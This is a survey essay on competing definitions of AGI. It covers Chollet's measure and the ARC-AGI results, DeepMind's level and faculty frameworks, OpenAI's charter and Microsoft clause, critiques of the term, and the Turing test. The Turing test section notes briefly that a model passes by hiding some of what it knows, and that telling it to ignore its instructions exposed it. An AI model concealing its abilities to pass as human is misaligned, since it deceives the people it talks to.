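François Chollet objected instead to judging intelligence by skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can make a program skilled at a task by building in their own knowledge of it or by supplying practically unlimited practice. A program that only looks up the most similar situation in its records could master any video game if the records were dense enough, but it would be no better prepared for the next game. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account the knowledge it started with, how much practice it had, and how far the task differed from the practice.

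His formula, for a chosen range of tasks and a fixed standard of success, is

$$I = \underset{T}{\text{average}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} \Pr(C)\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\right].$$

*T* is a task, *θ* is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and *ω* is the value that people place on solving it. *C* is a course of practice that brings the system up to that level, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that the system gets it. The other terms compare lengths of programs, using Kolmogorov complexity again:

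- *P*, for priors, is the share of the shortest adequate solution that the system already contains before practice.
- *E*, for experience, is the amount of relevant information that practice adds, as a share of the solution's length. Repeating what the system already knows adds nothing.
- *GD*, for generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution still missing when one has both the starting system and the shortest program that handles the practice examples perfectly.

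Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on the test point, −0.1, which should be "true". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. The shortest rule that fits past examples can therefore discard information needed for new cases. This emphasis differs from Legg and Hutter's, although the comparison is inexact because they apply Occam's razor to explanations of the world and Chollet is discussing rules for behaviour.

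To see how the ratio works, suppose the shortest solution to a task is 100 bits long and two systems each start with 20 of those bits. One reaches the required skill after taking in 20 relevant bits, and the other needs 40. If the generalisation difficulty is 0.6 for both, the faster learner scores 0.6/(0.2 + 0.2) = 1.5 and the slower one scores 0.6/(0.2 + 0.4) = 1. A third system has the whole solution built in, so its *P* is 1. It has nothing left to work out, so its generalisation difficulty and score are both 0, even if it performs the task perfectly.

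The two measures differ most clearly on an agent that only looks up stored actions. Legg and Hutter place no restriction on how an agent acquires its behaviour. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent could score well just by following a list of what AIXI would do for some initial number of steps. On Chollet's measure, that agent would score almost nothing, and the credit would belong to whoever compiled the list.

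Chollet's formula is no easier to calculate, since it contains Kolmogorov complexities too. Its result also depends on which tasks people include and how much they value them, but Chollet acknowledges this and regards the formula as a guide for designing tests, not as the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. That seems right, since a retired judge who learns slowly but reasons well about hard cases has something most people would call intelligence, and Chollet's measure would largely miss it.

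### The ARC-AGI tests

Along with his definition, Chollet published a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids (3.3 on average). In a simple task, the left-hand grid in each pair might contain closed green outlines, and the right-hand grid the same outlines filled with yellow. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the answer for a new grid, with every cell correct. The tasks use no words or cultural symbols and require only what psychologists think infants know or soon learn, such as that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and the basics of counting and geometry. Chollet kept some of the tasks secret so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

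Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop later set up the ARC Prize Foundation, which has released two more versions of the ARC benchmark. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids but makes the rules more complex. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games in which the player has to discover both the controls and the goal.

| Version | Human results | Early AI results | Best AI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
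| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Above 95% | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98.5% (several models) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 60% on average; at least two people solved each task | Below 10% | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | People solved every game | Below 1% | 100% (GPT-6.2) |

The latest figures are from ARC Prize's *Results*. The human figure for ARC-AGI-1 is Chollet's, as reported in The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, and the 60% human average for ARC-AGI-2 is from *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. The human results measure different things. People collectively solved every game in ARC-AGI-3, though each person did not necessarily solve them all. The ARC-AGI-2 figure is an average, so a system that scores 95.8% is well above the average person.

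For years, results on the first version supported Chollet's view that bigger language models were only accumulating skills. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a much stronger model, scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computation. Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase" (quoted in Willison, 2024) and said o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier GPT models never had. He also said that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice tasks.

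Scores were low again on ARC-AGI-2. When the benchmark launched, ARC Prize (2025) reported 0% for language models that don't reason at length and single digits for those that do. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that the best entry in the 2025 public competition, which limited entrants' computing power, reached 24%. The leading companies' models passed 90% in July 2026.

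The third version counts actions as well as successes. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score for each level is the human's number of actions divided by the AI's, squared and capped at 100%. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI gets 25%; if it needs 100, it gets 1%. At launch, the human number came from the second-best of ten people playing each game for the first time. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 scored close to 100% in early September.

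These results depend on the set-up, since GPT-6 Astra did far better when the software preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize's table lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches its score with preserved reasoning, so the 100% for GPT-6.2 probably comes from the same set-up. Chollet considers such settings fair if a company offers them to all its customers and didn't develop them for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He objects to software tailored to the benchmark, because its designers then supply what he calls the priors. In an experiment at the launch, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 with hand-made software scored 97.1% on a game that the software's designers knew and 0% on one they didn't.

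### What Chollet makes of the scores

Chollet does not think a high score on his tests proves AGI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which he reviewed before publication, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but not AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the real world often has neither. ARC Prize had already said at the launch that full marks would not prove AGI.

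When the third version came out, he said that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. But he also expected companies to beat it the same way they beat ARC-AGI-2, at greater expense. A Fast Company interview, quoted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, calls this method "preemptive brute forcing", in which developers try to guess every task that might come up and train on all of them.

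In terms of his formula, a score on ARC-AGI-1 or 2 measures a system's skill but gives little information about *P* and *E*, the priors and experience it used to get there. ARC-AGI-3 measures part of the experience by counting the actions a player takes before mastering a game, and Astra needed 51.7% fewer per level than the median person who completed it. None of these scores includes practice before the test. If a company trained its model on a million similar games, the hidden ones would be less new to it than they look.

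This objection has limits. *P* includes only information that helps with the particular task, so a million games matter only to the extent that they resemble the hidden one. People also bring years of experience with games and puzzles to the test. The results suggest that, once play begins, the best models now learn small, unfamiliar, rule-governed games at least as efficiently as people do. This goes far beyond Chollet's 2019 description of deep learning systems as able to handle only situations close to their training data. It doesn't show that the models can learn every human skill as efficiently as people do, which would also require tests of learning over weeks, with vague goals and physical materials.

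### Adapting with too little knowledge and too few resources

The computer scientist Pei Wang, who has worked on general-purpose reasoning systems since the 1990s, defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Working under that condition means having finite computing power, having to respond in real time, and being open to tasks and information that nobody planned for.

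For Wang, intelligence is the ability to act and adapt without enough information or time. A doctor alone in a village clinic uses it when a patient's symptoms fit several illnesses, the laboratory is a day away, and another patient is waiting. She can't consider every possibility, so she acts on her best guess and revises it when the fever doesn't fall. A program that sorts a list of names doesn't use intelligence in this sense, because it has a complete method and all the information and time that the method requires.

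By Wang's definition AIXI isn't intelligent at all, because it has unlimited time to think and never has to decide what to ignore. Yet no agent can beat it on Legg and Hutter's scale. Unlike the two formulas, Wang's definition takes limits on computation into account. Legg and Hutter's score doesn't depend on how much computation an agent uses, and Chollet's main formula counts only information, although he suggests adding time, energy or computation where they matter.

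The weakness of Wang's definition is its lack of a scale. A thermostat that slowly learned a household's habits might qualify in a small way, and the doctor would qualify too, but the definition gives no way to measure how much more intelligent she is. It is more useful for deciding what kind of system to build than for deciding whether someone has built AGI.

### Whether any intelligence is general

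All three definitions assume that one system can outperform another across a wide range of problems. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s, seem to rule this out. They imply that any two methods of learning or searching perform equally well on average over all possible problems, if every problem counts equally.

Suppose a program sees five digits, each 0 or 1, and has to guess the sixth. If it sees 00000, the full string must be 000000 or 000001, and each possible guess is right for one of them. The same holds for every other opening, so if all 64 possible six-digit strings are equally likely, no method of guessing beats a coin toss. A method can do better only if some strings are more likely than others and its built-in leanings, or inductive bias, favor the likelier ones.

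The theorems don't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure because it gives simple environments more weight. But Leike and Hutter's proof shows that the ranking of agents then depends on which environments one has chosen to call simple. An agent can be good only at problems drawn from some range, and someone has to specify that range.

Some psychologists doubt the idea of general intelligence for other reasons. Alison Gopnik, who studies how children learn, has argued that there is no such thing, natural or artificial, because different cognitive abilities, such as exploring and making good use of what one already knows, can work against each other. Although adults are better at almost anything that requires a plan, preschool children in one of her group's experiments more readily worked out an unusual rule, that a machine lit up only when two objects were on it together.

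An example from Legg and Hutter shows how this kind of trade-off can reverse a ranking. One agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round. Another spends 80 rounds exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1 per round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Which agent ranks as more intelligent depends on how many rounds are counted. Gopnik's point is therefore a good reason to distrust a single number, but a weaker reason to give up the idea of breadth, since most children become adults who can still explore when they have to.

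The psychologist Steven Pinker has complained that descriptions of AGI tend to be either circular or mystical. They are circular if they say only that the machine will be smarter than people in every way, and mystical if they credit it with the ability to solve any problem. AIXI comes close to being mystical, because no physical machine could run it. Chollet's definition is neither, because it requires people to name the tasks and then measures how efficiently a system learns them.

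### "Universal" and "broad enough"

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, then leaving his post at Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and called the concept "complete BS". He said that people are under an illusion when they think of themselves as general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* recounts. Hassabis thought LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but maintained that the brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

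LeCun answered by calculating that practically all conceivable visual tasks are beyond any human brain. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible images. A simple visual task assigns a yes or a no to each image, so there are 2 raised to the power 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible tasks. The brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> connections. At 32 bits each, describing them all takes 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, so brains can differ in at most 2 raised to the power 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> ways. The exponent for tasks has more than 300,000 digits, while the one for brains has 16.

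The arithmetic is right, but it would apply equally to any machine that could fit on Earth. In nearly all of those tasks, the yeses and noes follow no pattern, so the shortest description of the task is the full list of answers, and nobody will ever need to perform it. LeCun's calculation shows that human intelligence isn't universal, which Hassabis had already granted.

Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet, because a laptop with unlimited time and memory would eventually find any computable rule by trying every possible program in turn. People are impressive because they learn so many things within a lifetime, from a modest number of examples.

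Better evidence of human specialisation comes from tasks that people might want to do. In Chollet's example, people are very good at finding a short route through a set of points on a page, probably because they can use abilities that evolved for navigation. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They solve packing puzzles easily in two dimensions, less easily in three and hardly at all in four. Few can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads.

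Chollet compares the mind to the body. Human bodies evolved for life on the African savannah, yet people climb Everest and swim the Channel, though they would die at once on Venus. A fit person's physical ability is general in the sense that it extends well beyond the conditions that shaped it, but it is not universal. Similarly, people evolved to find food and mates but can learn linear algebra, law and the piano. They can also write a program that finds the longest route, although Chollet would say that such aids extend human generality without making it universal.

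So LeCun is right that human intelligence is specialised, and Hassabis is right that it is general, if "general" means broad enough for the world that people face. AGI needs this meaning of "general". It is less precise than Legg and Hutter's, because people have to decide which tasks belong to their world, and the list changes as they invent new ones. LeCun's objection applies only to the name "AGI". In a February 2025 talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called the term a misnomer and described the machines he wanted to build instead, with memory, planning and a model of the physical world. A later paper he co-wrote proposes calling the goal "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*.

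## Definitions by level of performance and by paid work

Even if "general" means able to handle the range of situations people face, a definition of AGI must still specify which tasks the machine has to perform and how well. Researchers at Google DeepMind compare a system with skilled adults, task by task. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, instead asks whether a machine can outperform people at paid work.

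### The "Levels of AGI" grid

In *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, including Shane Legg, reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them.

1. A definition should concern what a system can do and ignore how it does it. The system doesn't have to think like a person or be conscious.
2. The system must be both broad and good. A model that will attempt any mathematics problem but often gets it wrong is not good enough.
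3. The tasks are cognitive, and they include "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical abilities make a system more general, but AGI doesn't require them.
4. It is enough to show that a system can do the tasks. Nobody has to put it to work.
5. The test tasks should resemble things that people value in real life, including social and artistic things, even if they are hard to score.
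6. The definition should mark stages on the way to AGI as well as the end.

The resulting grid has two columns for breadth, "narrow" and "general", and a row for each level of performance. Level 0 is for things that aren't AI, such as a calculator.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
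| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | The voice assistant Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The grammar checker Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A general system's level is the standard it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the best language models were already Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, so they classed the models as Emerging AGI. They thought Legg's own standard, typical human performance on cognitive tasks, best matched Competent AGI.

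A system's level can depend on what "most" means. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and a system reaches the 95th percentile on 60 of them and the 10th percentile on the other 40. If "most" means more than half, the system is an Expert AGI. If it means at least 90, the system isn't even Competent. Morris and colleagues expect the right proportion to be very high but less than 100%. They decline to give a figure or propose a list of tasks, so assigning a level to a real system is still a matter of judgement.

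The percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill being tested. A test of written English, for example, would compare the system with people who are literate and fluent in English. A good tax lawyer who can't read Finnish, write a computer program or compose a fugue would fall below the median on each of those tasks. If the test includes many specialised skills, no human being would qualify as a Competent AGI. The level describes something closer to the combined abilities of a workforce than to those of one person.

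According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the grid's columns treat breadth as all or nothing, and propose five levels of generality instead. The objection seems fair, since a program that does all of a law firm's paperwork is much broader than Deep Blue but may not be general.

### From levels to profiles

Google DeepMind published a different framework in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Morris and Legg, divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Researchers would give a system and a large sample of people the same unpublished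 tasks, under the same conditions and with the same tools, then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty.

The result is a profile of ten scores instead of a level. The comparison group also differs, since it is a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and the same sample would be used for all ten faculties. The lawyer's ignorance of Finnish would hardly matter, because few people in the sample would know any.

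Few people would score above the median on all ten faculties. If people's scores on the faculties were unrelated, only 1 person in 1,024 would do it (a half multiplied by itself ten times). People who do well on one faculty tend to do well on others, but even if the scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, the proportion would be only 1 in 11. Burnell and colleagues write that a system which lags behind humans in any faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. If lagging means scoring below the median, most people can't match it either. A system's score would therefore have to be very low to show that it lacked something ordinary people have.

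The framework is so far a plan, and its only published profiles describe three hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say that existing tests have large gaps in their coverage of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

### AGI as paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Like the Levels of AGI, this definition doesn't depend on how the machine works, and economic value is a possible measure. But Morris and colleagues point out that some tasks requiring intelligence, such as those that involve emotional understanding, have no clear price. The definition also leaves unclear whether physical work counts. They infer that physical work is excluded, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021.

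"Levels of AGI" places the OpenAI charter's definition at Level 4, which seems too high. An employer who wants to replace an average bookkeeper doesn't need a machine that beats 99% of bookkeepers. If "humans" in the charter means typical workers, Level 2 would be closer.

The term acquired legal force through OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, which invested in the company in 2019. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording over the years. Under the agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the two companies needed a way to tell when that had happened. In December 2024, The Information reported on their 2023 agreement, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under that agreement, according to the documents, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had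 systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

A threshold like this is easier to check than the charter's, but it has little to do with general intelligence. A narrow system that designed several very successful drugs might earn $100 billion without being able to read a contract. A fully general system might never earn that much if rivals had equally good machines and competition pushed prices down to cost.

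In October 2025, OpenAI announced that under a new agreement with Microsoft, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now last through 2032 and cover models built after AGI, so less depended on whether OpenAI had reached it. In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI hadn't changed.

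Two months later the companies rewrote the deal again. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI will pay it a share of revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total. OpenAI (2026) describes these payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison takes that phrase to mean the clause no longer applies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* states that it is gone.

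### Three hard cases

Suppose a company builds a machine that passes every test of office work but keeps it in the laboratory during safety checks. Morris and colleagues would call it AGI. They think a definition based on economic value implies that the machine must be in use, because an unused machine produces no value. The charter doesn't mention use, and the reported profit threshold required only the ability to earn the money, but nobody could reliably estimate what an unreleased product would earn.

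Morris and colleagues' rule is more sensible, since a surgeon keeps her skill while she is on holiday. But it makes a claim harder to check, because real use can reveal weaknesses that tests miss. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2, which draws pictures from written descriptions, as Expert, but said it might be only Competent in practice because most users couldn't write the descriptions that brought out its best work.

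A second machine does most paid jobs better than people but can't learn a new one. When a hospital changes its booking system, the machine keeps filling in the old forms until its developer retrains it. The machine seems to meet the charter's definition. It would fail Chollet's, which is about learning, and Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new tasks a prerequisite for generality. In Burnell and colleagues' framework, it would score very low for learning but perhaps well on the other nine abilities. If the developer retrained the machine every night, the hospital might not notice the problem. But the machine would then depend on its engineers to learn, so it might not be "highly autonomous", as the charter requires.

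The third case is an economy whose mix of work changes. Suppose all paid work is worth $100 billion a year, $60 billion for desk work and $40 billion for physical work. A machine that outperforms people at all the desk work and none of the physical work outperforms them at 60% of the work by value, so it meets the charter's definition. Competition from the machine then cuts the price of desk work by three-quarters. If customers buy the same amount as before, desk work falls to $15 billion and physical work stays at $40 billion. The machine now outperforms people at only 27% of the work by value, so it is no longer AGI, though its abilities have not changed.

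Using the prices and jobs of a fixed year, such as 2018, would avoid this, but the definition would then ignore every job that appeared later. The Levels of AGI have a milder version of the problem. Morris and colleagues want testers to keep adding new tasks, so a system could drop a level, but only by failing at a task, not because a price had changed. The ten faculties are more stable, though they also reflect their time, since they include understanding computer code, which no psychologist would have listed in 1900.

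### The definitions side by side

| Definition | What it measures | Compared with whom | Do physical tasks count? | Does learning count? | What would refute a claim to have met it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Reward across all computable environments | Nobody | Only as simulated environments | Only if it brings reward | Nothing, because it has no threshold |
| ARC Prize, following Chollet | How efficiently a system acquires any skill that people can | People learning the same skill | "Any skill" suggests yes | Yes, it is the whole standard | A skill that people learn and the system can't, or learns less efficiently |
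| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten domains based on human intelligence tests | A well-educated adult | No | Partly, as long-term memory storage | A total below 100% |
| Morris and colleagues, Level 2 | Performance on most cognitive tasks | The median adult who has the skill | Not required | Yes | Failure on enough tasks, but they don't say how many |
| Burnell and colleagues | Ten faculties, with a score for each | Adults who finished secondary school | Partly, as control of movement | Yes, as one faculty of ten | A clear weakness in any faculty |
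| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | "Humans", without saying which | It doesn't say | Not explicitly | People still doing better at half the work or more |
| Reported 2023 agreement | Ability to generate profit | Nobody | No | No | Systems unable to earn about $100 billion |

Morris and colleagues say that finding tasks people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system is not AGI at a given level. This conflicts with their view that a real AGI would probably fail a few tasks. Until someone sets how many failures are allowed, a company and its critics can agree on every failure and still disagree about whether the system is AGI. The charter has the same problem, and it also needs an agreed way to value work.

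### Whether to drop the term

Some researchers think better definitions won't help. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that AGI shouldn't be the field's overarching goal. They describe six "traps" they believe talk of AGI makes worse.

Their first complaint is that a shared word makes people think they share a goal when they don't. The vagueness also makes scientific claims hard to refute. If a laboratory reports "progress towards AGI", it is unclear what result would have counted as no progress. Researchers can then present choices about values as technical ones, and one of the paper's examples is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) makes a related criticism of the Levels of AGI framework, which it calls "purportedly deflationary" because the framework's initial stated aim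 is only to provide a common language for comparing models. The framework's fifth principle supports the criticism, since somebody has to decide which tasks people value.

The other traps concern who chooses the goals and why. Money or luck can make a goal popular whether or not it is worthwhile, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite OpenAI's economic definition and the race for top benchmark scores as examples. The promise of a general tool also lets developers put off deciding what it is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, from the variety of tasks a system can do to how much its performance surprises people. They also say that the pursuit of AGI tends to exclude experts from other fields and the communities who will live with the technology. They cite Melanie Mitchell, among others, who complains that people who claim to be building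 a counterpart to human intelligence often ignore disputes about it among psychologists and cognitive scientists.

They recommend replacing the single general goal with many specific ones, chosen by a wider range of people. A hospital and a software company could then each say what they need from a system and test for it, without agreeing on whether it is intelligent. They also suggest that if the field does want a single goal, it should be supporting and benefiting human beings, which is a better aim than AGI but even vaguer as a research target.

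Blili-Hamelin and colleagues agree that Morris and colleagues reduce some of the confusion about AGI by separating the disagreements, but they doubt that a more careful definition would resolve it. They argue that many people embrace AGI because they want one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the word now has so much cultural weight that no careful definition can control how people use it.

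But vague terms can guide research. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves mention privacy and fairness. Scholars have argued that disagreement about privacy is useful because it lets the concept adapt to new technology, and computer scientists have several incompatible mathematical definitions of fairness. Similarly, in work on AGI, Chollet's dissatisfaction with existing measures of intelligence led him to design a new kind of test, and Hendrycks and colleagues produced a score that shows where a model is weak. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that tests like Chollet's are worthwhile, because they too become contests for the top score.

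Much of the evidence that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues present consists of problems that AI research would have even without the term "AGI". Researchers chase benchmark scores and make vague claims about "understanding" without mentioning AGI, and the paper doesn't measure how much the term adds to these habits. The paper is more persuasive about goals than about vocabulary. A researcher can use "AGI" for a broad area of study as long as she states what she is measuring, but a contract needs more precise terms. OpenAI and Microsoft tried using a sum of money, then a panel of experts, and finally settled on dates, which are specific in the way the paper recommends.

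### "Super Intelligence" as an official name

The US government has since made the vocabulary more confusing. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The aim was to improve the technology's poor public image, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. The order covers official correspondence, websites and reports but changes no statute, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis. For now, "Super Intelligence" has the same legal definition that "artificial intelligence" had. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition, which only Congress could enact.

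Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for machines that surpass the best human minds. It is the top level of Morris and colleagues' grid, where a general system outperforms every human at a wide range of tasks. Their grid gives software that detects abusive comments as an example of Competent Narrow AI, but a federal agency following the order would call that software Super Intelligence.

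Some federal agencies still said "AI" instead of the new name in December 2026, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). Trump has said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, will make the new name mandatory. Neither the White House nor the commission had given details when The Straits Times published *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026).

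## Whether today's systems already meet the definition

In a short Comment in the journal Nature in February 2026, four scholars at the University of California San Diego gave a five-step argument that AGI already exists. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy to machine learning, start by defining AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. In Johnson's account for the university, they ask for breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance in each.

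1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence therefore can't require anything that individual people lack. It doesn't require perfection, because experts make mistakes even in their own fields. It doesn't require mastery of every task or superiority to humans either.
3. It doesn't require working the way a human does, because the human brain is only one possible design.
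4. We judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and we should judge machines the same way.
5. The best language models behave at least as intelligently as the people we credit with general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence for the last step into three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. They judged that models had reached the first two.

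The second step excludes demands that ordinary people would fail, such as never stating a falsehood with confidence, but it can't exclude a demand for an ability that nearly everyone has, such as the long-term memory storage that GPT-5 lacked.

Chen and colleagues respond to the objection about slow learning by saying that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year. That is true of their chess, but the faster learner would probably do better at a newly invented game. The faster learner is also more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

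Chen and colleagues also deny that a general intelligence needs goals of its own or a body. They compare a model that acts only on request to the Oracle of Delphi, and point out that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intelligence. Two commenters on Daily Nous found these replies too quick. Will Conner thought it plausible that a *general* intelligence must form new goals when its situation changes. Daniel Story noted that Chen and colleagues had defined AGI by what humans can do, which includes controlling a body.

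### Turing's test

The first tier takes its name from Alan Turing's 1950 proposal. Turing considered "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and must work out which is which. Turing forecast that machines would one day play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, reads the game as a way to judge intelligence, not as a formal test for it.

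Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. (This is Benjamin Bergen, not Leon.) Each interrogator had five minutes to question a person and an AI system side by side on a split screen. Some models received only basic instructions to pass as human. Others also had to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. A system that interrogators couldn't tell from a person would win half its games.

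| System | Persona? | Interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

With the persona, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human more often than they chose the real person. Even without the persona, the model met Turing's forecast, since interrogators correctly identified the person only 64% of the time.

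These percentages do not measure intelligence. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge in both conditions, yet its success rate doubled when it was given a character to play. ELIZA, which follows a few simple rules for turning a user's remarks into replies, did about as well as GPT-4o. The games were also short, with a median of eight messages. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of them and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they wrote something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions. Not knowing something was also a good sign that a witness was human, so a model has to hide some of what it knows to pass.

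Turing also had a more probing version of the game in mind. He compared it to an oral examination, which can reveal whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Rapaport thinks that language models pass with ordinary users in friendly conversation, but not with experts who probe for weaknesses. Jones and Bergen's result is good evidence that the models pass with ordinary users, but little evidence of how they would do with experts.

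### Whether behaviour can be enough

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* against inferring general intelligence from behaviour, because very different processes can produce the same behaviour. Pigeons trained to pick out photographs with people in them also sorted new photographs correctly, but this didn't show that they could reason flexibly about anything else. In a more recent experiment, language models and people often agreed about which news sources were reliable, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident verdicts.

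The news experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. The models' overconfidence was visible in their answers, so a more thorough test of behaviour could detect it. Showing that no behavioural test could be enough would require a machine that behaves perfectly but isn't intelligent.

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that converses by looking up stored conversations. Suppose a huge team of programmers writes down every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour, perhaps by working out what one programmer's Aunt Bertha would say at each point. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After the interrogator replies, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and it continues this way. It would answer everything sensibly, but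 Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

Such a table could not physically exist. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, starts from an estimate that English carries about one bit of information per character. There are then roughly 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible conversations of *n* characters, and the table needs an entry for each. He puts the storage capacity of the entire accessible universe at no more than 10<sup>200</sup> bits, which is a generous limit. The table outgrows the universe when

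$$2^n = 10^{200}, \qquad n = 200 \times \log_2 10 \approx 664.$$

That is about 130 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could hold 10<sup>1200</sup> bits, four minutes of speech would exhaust it.

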